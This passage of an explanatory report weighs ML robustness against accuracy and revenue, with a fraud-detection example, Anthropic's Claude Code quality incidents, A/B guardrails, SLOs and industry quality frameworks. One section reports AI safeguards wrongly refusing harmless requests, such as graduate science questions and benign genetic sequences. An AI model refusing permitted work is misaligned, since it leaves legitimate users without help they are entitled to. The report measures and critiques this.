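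Users complained from early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from normal variation and opened an investigation only in late August. The routing fault went about three weeks without an investigation and 30 days without a fix. The company's benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, engineers' spot checks and trial releases to small groups all failed to detect the problem. Anthropic says its evaluations failed partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems.

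The share of affected requests understated the fault's effect on users. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Once that happened, later messages in the conversation tended to go to the same server. Anthropic does not report how much worse the answers were, so outsiders can calculate how long the failure lasted but not its total shortfall.

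Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. In spring 2026, users again complained about Claude Code before the company had found the causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- From March 4 to April 7 (34 days), the model by default spent less effort on reasoning. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results, which Anthropic accepted in return for faster answers and later called the wrong trade-off.
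- From March 26 to April 10 (15 days), a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and trial use by staff.
- From April 16 to 20 (4 days), an instruction to write shorter answers reduced the quality of code. Several weeks of tests had found no decline, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

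These changes affected the software around the model, while the service that gives other developers direct access to Claude worked normally. Tests of the model alone would therefore have missed them. Anthropic has since promised broader tests, gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which it observes a change before releasing it more widely.

Fortune (2026) reports that several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. It gives no total, so the effect on revenue is unknown.

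### Testing recovery with drills

Real incidents are too rare and expensive to be the only way a company measures recovery. It can also run drills, in which it causes a fault on purpose and times the response. Pan and colleagues recommend injecting crashes, missing data and wrong values, then checking whether the system detects, contains and recovers from them. They also list the share of rollbacks that succeed as a measure.

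The shop could run a drill in four steps:

1. Replay a past day's orders, with known outcomes, through two copies of the system.
2. At a time that the staff on call don't know, start sending one copy the account age in months instead of days.
3. Record when an alarm goes off, when staff switch to the simple rules, and when both copies give the same results again.
4. Add up the extra frauds missed and good orders blocked by the disturbed copy.

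*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) applies the same kind of comparison to AI agents that help prevent overloads in power grids. In a simulation, the researchers replaced some of an agent's readings with zeros or wrong values, typically for about half an hour, and left the grid unchanged. They then measured the area between the agent's results with and without the disturbance. The undisturbed run gives an exact baseline, whereas after a real incident the shop has to estimate how many frauds it would have caught without the failure.

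Drills should include the rollback, since an old model may no longer work with the current data format. Ten successful rollbacks in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The shop can also test its investigators by adding marked copies of past frauds to the orders they audit and counting how many they find.

Drills are likely to underestimate how long it takes to find and repair a real failure, because the organisers choose faults they already understand. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of its 2026 reasoning bug. The bug involved three parts of the company's software, and two unrelated experiments had helped to hide it.

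A copy may also lack the load and outside connections of the live system. Once drills on the copy succeed, the shop could break the account-age feed for 1% of live orders, with an automatic stop after an hour. At a recall of 30%, the system would miss about one extra fraud a day among those orders, so an hour-long drill would cost about $4 in expected chargebacks.

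## Weighing robustness against accuracy and revenue when releasing a model

Suppose the shop has to choose between its current fraud model, A, and a new one, B. Model B does slightly worse in ordinary months but catches far more fraud of a type missing from its training data. Each missed fraud costs the shop $70 in goods, and each good order blocked costs it $30 in margin. In a stress month, 25,000 extra fraudulent orders of a new type arrive before anyone can adapt the model.

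| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on familiar fraud | 90% | 86% |
| Good orders blocked | 0.50% | 0.52% |
| Recall on a new type of fraud | 20% | 67% |
| Shop's profit in an ordinary month | $500,000 | $480,000 |
| Shop's profit in a stress month | −$900,000 | −$100,000 |

In an ordinary month, B misses 200 more frauds than A and blocks 199 more good orders, which together cost about $20,000. In a stress month, A misses 20,000 of the extra frauds and B misses about 8,250, so the shop loses goods worth $1.4 million with A and about $580,000 with B.

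The shop could choose between them by any of four rules:

| Rule | What the shop has to supply | Model it would choose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | A weight for each measure | Depends on the weights | Strengths can cancel a dangerous weakness |
| Minimum thresholds | The worst acceptable value of each measure | B, if the model must catch half of new fraud | No ranking among models that pass |
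| Guardrails in an A/B test | A tolerated loss for each measure, and enough customers | A, if the test month is calm | Covers only conditions during the test |
| Expected loss | The probability and cost of each condition | B, if more than 2.4% of months are stress months | Rare events are hard to estimate |

### Weighted scores

A weighted score multiplies each measure by a weight and adds the results. With a weight of w on familiar fraud, the shop's score could be

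score = w × (recall on familiar fraud) + (1 − w) × (recall on new fraud)

With equal weights, B scores 76.5% and A scores 55%. If familiar fraud gets 95% of the weight, A scores 86.5% and B about 85%. The two models tie when familiar fraud gets about 92% of the weight. If the weights match the shares of familiar and new fraud that the shop expects, each score is the model's expected overall recall. If the weights are chosen only because they sound reasonable, the score doesn't have that meaning, and a manager who prefers one model can usually find weights that favour it.

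Measures in different units, such as recall and response time, also need a common scale. One method scores each measure from 0 for the worst candidate to 1 for the best. With only A and B, the 4-point gap on familiar fraud then counts as much as the 47-point gap on new fraud. If familiar fraud has a weight of 60%, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Adding a poor third model that catches 50% of familiar fraud and 20% of new fraud raises B's score on familiar fraud from 0 to 0.9. B then beats A by 0.94 to 0.60, although neither model has changed.

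In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) explain why Spotify, their employer, does not rely on a single combined measure. Designing one generally takes long research and strong agreement within the company. A company with several kinds of business may need more than one, and staff may struggle to understand results from a complicated formula.

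Weighted scores are more useful for searching through many candidates. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google searches for better designs of the model that predicts clicks on search ads. A search program scores each design on its accuracy, minus a penalty for missing a compute target. Engineers run it with several targets, such as 85%, 90% and 95% of the current model's compute, then choose the design that uses the least compute and is as accurate as the current model. One search cut the time per training step by 16% without reducing accuracy. The exact weight in the score matters less because the engineers make the final choice with an accuracy threshold.

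### Minimum thresholds

The shop could require a model to catch at least 85% of familiar fraud and 50% of new fraud, and to block no more than 0.6% of good orders. Model A fails the second requirement, and model B meets all three. Thresholds like these are easy to explain. They also suit harms that the shop would not accept for any amount of revenue, such as leaking customers' data, because a good result on one measure cannot make up for a bad result on another.

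However, a model that barely misses a threshold fails just like one that misses it by a wide margin. A model that resembled B but caught 95% of familiar fraud and 49% of new fraud would fail, even though it would earn more than B as long as no more than a tenth of months were stress months. Thresholds also do not help the shop choose between two models that pass.

Measurement error matters most when a model's recall is near the limit. With 400 test frauds of the new type, a model that truly catches 50% of such frauds will pass a 50% minimum about half the time. The shop can require the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval to exceed 50%, which means a measured recall of about 54%. A model that truly catches 55% will then fail about a third of the time, so a strict threshold needs a large test set.

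The limit a company sets on lost accuracy can decide which training method looks best. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) examines models that recognise where a photograph was taken. It compares a new method with ordinary adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to mislead it. If a company accepts a loss of at most 5 points on unaltered photographs, ordinary adversarial training produces no acceptable model, and the company has to keep the original, which scored zero under attack. The new method scored 47.3 and 55.3 under attack on two models, while losing 4.6 and 4.7 points on unaltered photographs. With a limit of about 15 points, ordinary adversarial training would have been the better choice.

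### Guardrail metrics in an A/B test

A guardrail metric is a measure that a change must not worsen by more than a set margin, whatever else it improves. Spotify's testing software recommends releasing a change only if it meets four conditions:

- at least one success metric, such as minutes of music played, improves significantly;
- every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test;
- no metric becomes significantly worse;
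- no quality check fails, such as the check that random assignment produced groups of the expected sizes.

Let δ be the true change in a guardrail metric, with negative values meaning harm, and let M be the margin. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the harm is at least as large as the margin:

δ ≤ −M

The guardrail passes only if the data rule out a fall larger than the accepted limit. Suppose a shop tests a new model on half of a month's orders and accepts a fall of up to 0.05 percentage points in the share of orders it approves. The difference in approval rate between the two halves has a standard error of about 0.02 points. If the approval rate falls by 0.01 points, the lower bound is −0.01 − 1.64 × 0.02 = −0.043, and the guardrail passes. If it falls by 0.02 points, the bound is −0.053, and the guardrail fails.

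An ordinary test for harm would show no significant decline in either case. It would also usually show none if the shop tested the model on only a few customers, so "no significant harm" can mean that the test was too small. A non-inferiority test that is too small usually fails, which gives the team a reason to run a larger one.

The margin is a business decision. Here it is worth 500 orders, or $50,000 in revenue, a month. Ten releases that each lower approvals by 0.04 points could all pass in large enough tests, but together they would lose the shop 4,000 orders a month. The shop could detect this by keeping a small group of customers on an old version. Spotify also checks guardrails for significant declines, partly because a team may set too wide a margin.

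### Why guardrails need more power but no correction for false positives

Schultzberg and colleagues show that guardrails, unlike daily drift tests, do not need a correction for false positives. Suppose a new model lowers approvals by the full margin. The shop releases it only if the approvals test passes by mistake, which has a probability of at most 5%, and every other guardrail passes too. More guardrails can only make this less likely:

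P(all guardrails pass) ≤ P(the approvals guardrail passes) ≤ 5%

Success metrics do need the correction, because a single false success is enough to meet the first of Spotify's conditions.

For guardrails, the problem is statistical power, which here means the probability that a harmless change passes. A change has to pass every guardrail, so each one is another chance of a wrong rejection. If five independent guardrails each have a power of 80%, the probability that a harmless change passes them all is

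0.8⁵ = 33%

With ten guardrails, a harmless change has an 11% chance of passing them all if each test is planned separately. A company that planned its tests this way would reject most of its harmless changes and might wrongly conclude that its developers rarely produce safe ones.

Schultzberg and colleagues keep the overall power at 80% by dividing the permitted 20% failure rate among the guardrails and the success requirement. With five guardrails and one success requirement, each test may fail a harmless change 20% / 6 ≈ 3.3% of the time, so it needs 96.7% power. By the standard sample-size formula, that requires about twice as many customers as 80% power.

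In Spotify's simulations with five independent success metrics and five independent guardrails, the full rule approved beneficial changes 26% of the time without corrections and 86% of the time with them. Omitting the corrections does less harm when guardrails are correlated. Five almost identical guardrails all passed 77% of the time without a correction.

Teams are tempted to leave guardrails out to avoid needing the larger sample. Schultzberg and colleagues point out that if managers still look at the omitted measures when they decide, the company faces the same risks but no longer controls them.

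A strict veto can also block too many useful changes. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents improve an industrial recommender. The system blocks changes that cause severe deterioration, refers moderate warnings to people, and only monitors some other measures.

A/B tests usually assume that customers in one group do not affect those in the other. Fraudsters can break this assumption, since a gang that model A blocks may try again with an account in model B's group, which makes B look worse. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) tests selection rules under these conditions, including one that can select nothing. It measures how often the selected changes violate the guardrail, excluding tests where the rule selected nothing. If a rule selects a change in 10 of 100 tests and 4 of those changes violate the guardrail, its error rate is 40%, compared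 with 4% if all tests were counted.

### Why a calm A/B test cannot replace a stress test

If the shop tests A against B in a calm month, the test covers only familiar fraud. The two models will approve almost the same share of orders, because B approves 200 more frauds and blocks 199 more good orders. Once the chargebacks arrive, A will look slightly better. The test will not show B's $800,000 advantage in a stress month.

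If 2.4% of months are stress months, a one-month test has a 2.4% chance of including one, and a year-long test has only about a one in four chance. Testing more customers does not raise these chances, because they all shop in the same months. If a stress month did occur during the test, the shop would learn about A's weakness by losing goods to real thieves.

A stress test, however, does not show how customers react to a model that blocks different orders or answers more slowly. The shop therefore needs both, and it should run the stress test first so that a model with an unacceptable weakness never handles real orders.

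### Expected loss in money

The expected-loss rule weights the profit under each condition by the probability of that condition. If p is the probability that a month is a stress month, the expected monthly profits are

A: (1 − p) × $500,000 − p × $900,000 = $500,000 − p × $1,400,000

B: (1 − p) × $480,000 − p × $100,000 = $480,000 − p × $580,000

The two are equal when p × $820,000 = $20,000, so B is the better choice if more than about 2.4% of months, or one in 41, are stress months. The shop can choose without knowing p exactly, by judging whether stress months are likely to come more often than about once every three and a half years.

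The break-even point depends on how well each model handles the new fraud and how quickly the shop repairs the problem:

| Assumption | B is better if stress months exceed |
|---|---|
| Figures as above | 2.4% |
| The shop stops the new fraud halfway through the month | 4.9% |
| B catches only 40% of the new fraud | 5.7% |

So faster repair can partly replace robustness. The last row matters because the 67% comes from a test on a known type of fraud, and B may do worse on the next type. If B caught no more of that fraud than A, the shop would pay $20,000 a month for no extra protection against it.

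The shop's own records give only a rough estimate of p. If the shop has gone 36 months without a stress month, the rule of three gives an upper bound on p of about 8%. Lowering that bound below 2.4% would take about ten years without a stress month.

Only the average estimate of p matters for expected profit. If the shop starts by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 36 calm months give an estimate of 1/38, or 2.6%, which favours B. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting assumption, gives 1.4%, which favours A. The choice therefore depends on the starting assumption, which the shop's data cannot test, so the shop should look for evidence elsewhere, such as the experience of other shops and card companies.

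It can also compare the costs of being wrong. If no stress month ever comes, choosing B costs $20,000 a month. If 8% of months are stress months, choosing A costs about $46,000 a month on average.

Of the four rules, only this one directly weighs small everyday gains against large occasional losses, but it requires a price for every kind of harm. The shop can price stolen goods fairly well, but it would have to guess the cost of a customer who never returns after a blocked order. A threshold works better for harms where no price seems acceptable.

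### Rare large losses and the worst months

The stress loss may be an average of very different months. If nine in ten of A's stress months end in a loss of $300,000 and one in ten in a loss of $6.3 million, the average is still $900,000. But a shop that has been through five stress months has a 59% chance of never having seen the large loss. In that case, it would estimate A's stress loss at $300,000 and prefer B only if more than 9.1% of months were stress months.

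In expected profit, a $900,000 loss also counts exactly 45 times as much as a $20,000 loss, although the larger loss might bankrupt the shop. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, addresses this by averaging only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5% of months.

If 2% of months are stress months, the worst 5% consist of those 2% and another 3% that are ordinary:

CVaR of A = (0.02 × −$900,000 + 0.03 × $500,000) / 0.05 = −$60,000

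CVaR of B = (0.02 × −$100,000 + 0.03 × $480,000) / 0.05 = $248,000

At this probability, A earns $3,600 a month more on average but does $308,000 worse in the worst 5% of months. If the shop combined the two measures by weighting CVaR by λ and expected profit by 1 − λ, it would choose B for any λ above about 1.2%.

An older measure, value at risk, gives only the boundary of the worst 5%. Here that boundary is $500,000 for A and $480,000 for B, so A does better on this measure, which does not reflect the stress months.

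CVaR depends on the cutoff, too. If model A occasionally loses $6.3 million in a month, its average over the worst 5% of months is still −$60,000, but its average over the worst 0.2% is −$6.3 million. A shop with $2 million in reserves should look at the 0.2% figure. It cannot estimate either figure from 36 months of records, because the worst 5% would be fewer than two months. It has to construct scenarios for bad months from stress tests and incidents at other companies.

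### What robustness costs in accuracy

Early research treated some loss of accuracy as unavoidable. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that Tsipras and colleagues showed that accuracy and robustness can inherently conflict for certain kinds of data. Ilyas and colleagues traced the conflict to features that help a model classify ordinary pictures but are sensitive to tiny changes. Later researchers reduced the loss with better training methods and additional unlabelled data. These theories don't predict how much accuracy a particular company's model will lose, so the company has to measure it.

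Papers on robust models often report how accurate the robust model is but not how accurate an ordinary model would have been, a comparison that a buyer needs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added this comparison for 186 adversarially trained image classifiers. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small pictures in 10 and 100 classes.

| Test | Average loss of ordinary accuracy, same or similar design | Same design only | Average accuracy under attack |
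|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, weaker attack | 3.5 points | 4.0 points | 76% |
| CIFAR-10, stronger attack | 7.6 points | 7.9 points | 53% |
| ImageNet | 8.5 points | 8.5 points | 47% |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.5 points | 14.0 points | 32% |

Bunzel compares the loss in accuracy to an insurance premium. A business might accept losing 2 points, but losing 10 could make a model unusable. He keeps accuracy and robustness as separate scores because a single number would hide how much of each a model offers.

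The figures are approximate because the ordinary models' accuracies come from published sources that may have used different training and test procedures. The robust models also date from 2018 to 2024, and newer ones tended to lose less accuracy. On ImageNet, the robust models' average ordinary accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024.

The shop cannot apply these losses to its own model. A 4-point fall in its accuracy would mean 40,000 more wrong decisions a month, over seven times as many as it makes now. The attacks also differ, because thieves who target the shop change prices, addresses and delivery times, while the attacks in these tests change pixel colours. The shop has to train a robust version of its own model and compare the two on the same orders.

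### Computing and delay

The cost of extra computation is easier to estimate. Google's ad model handles well over 100,000 requests a second, so any additional calculation directly raises its running costs. Anil and colleagues report that many published techniques, including running several models together, made the model significantly more accurate but were not worth their cost. A robustness technique would also have to justify its cost.

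Such costs can fall quickly. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller models that check conversations, to stop users from extracting dangerous information from its language models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's earlier system added 23% to computing costs. A more robust design cost about 50% more than that system. The researchers then cut the new design's cost by a factor of more than 40, mainly by screening all conversations with a very cheap check and passing only suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. If these figures are comparable, the extra computing cost fell from 23% to roughly 1%.

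The shop could use the same arrangement and send only borderline orders to a slower, more robust model. If every order went through the slower model, the delay could cost the shop more than the computing. With a 0.5% fall in conversion, like the one in Booking.com's slowdown experiment, the shop would lose 5,000 orders a month, or $150,000 in margin, more than seven times the ordinary-month difference between A and B.

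### Wrongly refused requests

Safeguards that block dangerous requests also block some harmless ones. Anthropic's earlier classifiers refused 0.38% of live traffic, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The newer system flagged 0.05% in a shadow deployment, where it checked live conversations without blocking any. That figure includes any requests that were dangerous, so the system wrongly flagged at most 0.05% of traffic.

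A low average rate of wrongful refusals can hide a high rate for one group of users. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the earlier system wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions in an easier chemistry test but 26% in a harder one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, so a company can sometimes reduce wrongful refusals by using more computing power.

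Claude Fable 5 shows the same pattern. When Anthropic launched the model in June 2026, it set the safeguards cautiously and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, with Opus 4.8 answering instead. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports how the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 with these substitute answers and with every refusal counted as a failure:

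| | With substitute answers | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 93.18% | 55.56% |

R&D World (2026) lists scores of 84.3 for Fable 5 and 88.0 for Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, on a test of command-line work. By this comparison, the additional safeguards lower the score by 3.7 points. A company that used Fable 5 for office work would hardly notice the safeguards, while a research laboratory might find the model useless.

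More refusals do not necessarily bring more protection. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how Claude models respond to genetic sequences. Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of toxin sequences and 37.6% of harmless ones, while Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% and 6.6%. The difference for toxins could be due to chance, but the difference for harmless sequences is too large for that. A buyer who compared only toxin refusal rates would miss most of the difference between the models.

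Anthropic's choice for Fable 5 resembles the shop's choice between A and B. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company knew that blocking almost all biology questions would frustrate legitimate users. It accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It published no estimates of the probabilities or losses involved, so outsiders cannot check whether the decision was right. By August it had retrained the biology classifier, which cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. A loss of usefulness that seems necessary for safety at launch may therefore be partly due to an imprecise safeguard.

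A company can also set different levels of caution for different users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Fable has strong safeguards and is for all users, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access to do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research. The shop could similarly use a lenient limit for long-standing accounts and a stricter one for new accounts. It would first have to repeat its stress test on account takeovers, because the lenient limit would make old accounts more valuable to thieves.

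## Running both sets of measures in an organisation

A release decision is based on test results from a single point in time. After release, the organisation needs a routine that sets which metrics staff check, how bad each one may get before someone must act, and who does what at that point. Software engineers have long used such routines for websites and other online services, and some companies now apply them to machine learning models.

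### Service-level objectives and error budgets

A service-level objective (SLO) is a target for a measured quality over a set period. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter from the company's guide for engineers who keep services running, recommends measuring quality as a ratio:

indicator = good events / all events

The error budget is the amount of failure that the objective allows, or 100% minus the objective. In Google's example, a service with a 99.9% objective receives 3 million requests in four weeks, so it may fail 3,000 of them. An outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half of the budget. The budget can also be measured in time. *Understanding error budget overspend* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) gives the example of a service that must be available 99.9% of the time, which allows 43 minutes of downtime every 30 days.

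Applying this to a model is harder, because somebody has to know soon after each event whether it was good or bad. A web server records a failed request immediately, but the shop waits 60 days to learn of a missed fraud. The most obvious objective, a minimum percentage of correct decisions, would also be a poor one. If the shop set it at 99.5% of orders, its model would miss the target in an ordinary month, with 99.45%, while approving every order would meet it.

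Google suggests testing correctness by feeding data with known answers into the live system. Every hour, the shop could send through marked copies of 200 past fraudulent orders that it kept out of training. The model normally catches 180 of them. Since it always gives the same order the same score, that number should change only when somebody changes the system or something breaks. The shop could count an hour as good if the system catches at least 160.

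If 99.5% of hours over 30 days must be good, the budget for bad hours is 0.5% of 720, or 3.6 hours. A fourth bad hour would exceed it.

When the account-age feed broke in the earlier example, recall fell to 30% for 12 hours, then rose to 60% for two days after the switch to the simple rules. In the hourly test, the system would have caught 60 of the 200 frauds before the switch and 120 after it. All 60 hours would therefore count as bad, nearly 17 times the budget. If the shop required only 100 catches, the 12 hours before the switch would still use more than three times the budget.

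The hourly test cannot detect the new type of fraud because all 200 test cases are of familiar types. The shop could add a slower objective to detect it, such as catching 85% of fraud each month, which allows 750 misses. An ordinary month has 500 misses, and the first month with the new type has 850. Chargebacks would reveal the excess two months late, so the shop still needs its monthly audit of suspicious orders.

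Robustness fits the scheme least well, because a stress test produces one result per run rather than a steady stream of events. The shop can instead set a limit and an expiry date for the result, for example by treating a test as failed once it is three months old or the model has changed.

The current model's 20% recall on a left-out type of fraud would break a 50% limit from the first day. For such cases, Google uses an aspirational objective, which a team tracks without having to act on it. This keeps the gap visible without treating it as a constant emergency, but the shop should also set a date when the objective becomes binding, because otherwise it may stay aspirational for years.

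### When the budget is spent

Google warns that an objective without an agreed policy is just another KPI. Product managers have to agree that performance below the objective is bad enough to justify engineers' time on fixing it. Developers have to agree to reduce risk once the error budget runs out, and operations staff have to believe they can meet the objective without exhausting themselves.

Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, shows what such an agreement can look like for an online game:

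- If the service has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks, the team stops all changes except the most urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its objective again.
- If one incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team has to write a postmortem, an account of what went wrong, with at least one top-priority repair.
- If one class of outage uses more than 20% of a quarter's budget, the next quarter's plan has to deal with it.
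- If people disagree about the calculation or the action, the chief technology officer decides.

Under the shop's objective, 20% of the budget is 43 minutes, so every bad hour would lead to a postmortem.

The freeze makes sense for ordinary software because, according to Thurgood, changes cause roughly 70% of outages. It also suits the shop after a faulty update. But when a new type of fraud has used up the budget, the shop needs to change the model, and a freeze would let the fraud continue. The shop's policy should therefore stop new features but allow retraining and new blocking rules if they pass the usual release tests.

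Thurgood's policy lets a team keep working on new features if another team's service caused the outage and that team has already frozen its own releases. This exemption is riskier for a model, which may depend on data from many other teams. The model's developers cannot repair the account-age feed, but they can make the model less dependent on it.

Google also checks whether its objectives match customers' experience. It compares budget losses with support tickets day by day, and in one example found a day with 40 tickets and no loss, which suggests that the indicator missed something. The shop could do the same for blocked orders, since honest customers complain about them. For missed fraud, it has to compare with chargebacks instead, because thieves don't complain when their orders go through.

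### One page of measures for the shop

The shop could show its business figures and robustness results side by side on one page, with an owner and an action for each risk. The limits below are illustrative.

| Risk | KPI | Accuracy measure | Robustness or resilience measure | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed fraud | Stolen goods cost at most $45,000 a month | Fewer than 23 frauds in the monthly audit of 1,000 suspicious orders | At least 50% recall on a left-out type of fraud | Head of fraud prevention | Have staff check unfamiliar orders, then retrain |
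| Good customers turned away | At least 98.9% of orders approved | At least 35% of sampled blocked orders are fraudulent | At most 1% of good orders blocked when account age is missing | Head of sales | Block fewer orders or restore the previous model |
| Broken data or software | Share of visitors who complete an order stays near normal | At least 160 of 200 test frauds caught in 99.5% of hours | Simple rules running within six hours in a drill | Engineer on call | Switch to the simple rules, then repair |
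| Wrong refunds by the assistant | Cost per refund request stays within plan | Errors in at most 10% of requests | No wrong refund in 200 attempts by testers | Head of customer service | Have staff approve every refund |

The measures in the first row give warning at different times. The stress test would have failed before any of the new fraud arrived. The audit has an 87% chance of raising an alarm in the first bad month. The cost of stolen goods rises from $35,000 to $59,500 that month, but the shop can't finish calculating it until 60 days later.

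Each limit has to trigger its action independently of the others. If managers wait to act on a bad stress test result until the KPI also worsens, they lose the early warning that the test was meant to provide. The page should also show when staff last measured each figure, and "not measured" should never appear in the same colour as "passed".

### Uber's two scores

*Model Excellence Scores*, a 2024 post by Uber engineers, applies the same ideas to a whole company. An indicator is a measured quantity, such as the age of the training data, and an objective is its target range. An agreement combines the indicators for one use of machine learning, such as predicting arrival times, into a pass or fail.

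Uber's indicators cover the quality and freshness of the training data, drift, the availability of explanations, and accuracy on live traffic. For each one, the company lists possible fixes, such as retraining on newer data. A designated team owns each model and receives its alerts. Because one model's output can be another's input, owners of related models also get a notice when quality falls.

A single pass or fail result is easy to read, but if one failed indicator fails the whole agreement, every added indicator makes a pass harder, as with guardrails in an A/B test. A manager who sees a fail still has to look up which indicator caused it and how much it matters.

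Uber reports a 60% improvement in the overall prediction performance of its models, but it does not define the measure, give the period or compare these models with others outside the scheme. The scores also prompted the company to introduce automatic retuning of all models, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from measuring and how much from better tools.

None of the listed indicators tests a model under conditions that have not yet occurred. Drift and live accuracy both describe traffic the model has already processed. But the post covers only some indicators, so Uber may measure robustness elsewhere.

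The company added a second score in 2025. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* explains that the older score follows qualities such as accuracy and drift, while the new one records whether the right safeguards are in place. It combines four kinds of coverage:

| Coverage | What Uber counts | What a high figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | Models in use that a team has evaluated in the last 30 days | Whether the test cases included anything unfamiliar |
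| Shadow deployment | Releases that first ran on live inputs without affecting users | Whether the old and new models share a weakness |
| Unit tests | Code that automatic tests run | Whether the tests check for the right result |
| Performance monitoring | Models with active monitoring and alerts | Whether the alerts would react to a given failure, and whether anyone would act |

Coverage measures whether checks exist, so a model with full coverage may still not be robust. For example, the shop's fraud model could score 100% on all four and still catch only 20% of a new type of fraud.

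Low coverage is more informative. A model without monitoring has a definite gap, which Uber can find without ground-truth labels and knows how to close. This matters at Uber's size, with more than 400 active uses of machine learning and over 20,000 training jobs a month. By mid-2025, the company had brought more than 75% of its critical models to at least the "Intermediate" level of safety.

Uber says it now detects within hours declines in quality that used to last for days, but it gives no incident counts. During a gradual rollout, the system automatically restores the old version if error rates, delays or processor use exceed their limits. A silent failure might not exceed any of these limits.

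The shop could add the share of its models that have been stress-tested in the past three months. This too would measure only coverage, so the shop should print the test results next to it.

### Booking.com's maturity framework

Castelli, Chouliaras and Goldenberg (2025), in *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality*, describe how Booking.com grades its machine learning systems on 25 properties, including monitoring, documentation, fairness and ownership. A system has no gap (0 points), a small gap (1) or a large gap (2) in each property, and its quality score is

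Q = 100 × (1 − sum of gaps / (2 × number of properties))

For example, a system with three large and four small gaps has a sum of 10 and a score of 100 × (1 − 10/50) = 80.

Every property has the same weight, so a missing owner lowers the score by 4 points, as much as unreadable code does. The framework compensates for this with five maturity levels, each with compulsory requirements. A system whose only gap is a missing owner scores 96 but does not reach even the first level.

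The level Booking.com expects of a system depends on how much the business relies on it. An experiment needs level 1, an ordinary system in use level 3 and a critical system level 5. A system is critical if, for instance, more than four teams or products depend on it or it generates more than 1% of yearly revenue. This spares small projects from rules that would take more work than they are worth.

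Robustness is one of the framework's seven groups of properties, but its requirements mostly concern how the system is run and maintained. The service has to be available as promised, at most 10% of automated pipeline runs may fail in a quarter, and teams have to keep the system adapted to its surroundings, for example by retraining it often. No requirement in the group calls for a test on altered or adversarial data, so a system can score 100 and still have a low robustness ratio.

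The company introduced the framework over two years. Castelli and colleagues report that quality rose in every system in the voluntary rollout and that more systems met almost every requirement. Monitoring remained a major gap, so the company built a central monitoring service instead of leaving each team to solve the problem.

These results show that teams adopted the practices. They are weaker evidence that the practices improved the models, because the score counts what the programme asked teams to do, and teams that volunteer may be keener than others. The paper includes nothing like Booking.com's earlier comparison of accuracy gains with business gains.

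Its individual cases are more convincing. In one, three teams shared responsibility for a model that recommended departure airports to people booking flights. When one of its data sources failed, the model began to recommend the most popular airport in the data. A later review found that gaps in ownership, testing, monitoring and robustness had delayed the discovery of the problem.

Booking.com also ran A/B tests comparing systems that it was not retraining on a schedule with cheap, simple alternatives. In most cases the alternative performed at least as well, within the permitted margin, although the systems had beaten such alternatives when new. Similar tests of systems without a clear owner led the company to remove dozens of them, and business results improved in some of these tests. The shop could likewise test its model against its simple rules once a year, on past orders with known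 outcomes.

### Evidence on monitoring in live use

Company accounts like these make up a large part of what is publicly known. Of the 94 sources in the November 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool:

| Evidence offered | Sources |
|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| Test on stored data or a controlled user study | 24 |
| Evaluation in live production | 9 |

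Vendors' websites and other material outside academic publishing account for 42 of the 45 without an evaluation. They often cite a tool's number of customers or volume of predictions, which shows that people use it but not that it finds faults. A vendor may have tested its tool privately, but a buyer can seldom learn from published evidence how many real failures the tool would catch and how many false alarms it would raise.

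The review divides a system into five layers: data preparation, the model, the control of multi-step agents, the servers, and the application with its business results. No source covered all five, and only eight covered four. Four layers would be complete coverage for a conventional model, such as a fraud model, because it has no agent layer. But most sources covered far fewer, and a company that monitors only one or two layers can see that results have worsened without being able to tell where the problem began.

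Finding the cause was the difficulty reported most often, by 31 sources. Only three sources help to link technical measures to business results, and few evaluations measured business outcomes. The shop therefore has to use its own incidents and drills to estimate how much money a given monitor will save.

### False alarms

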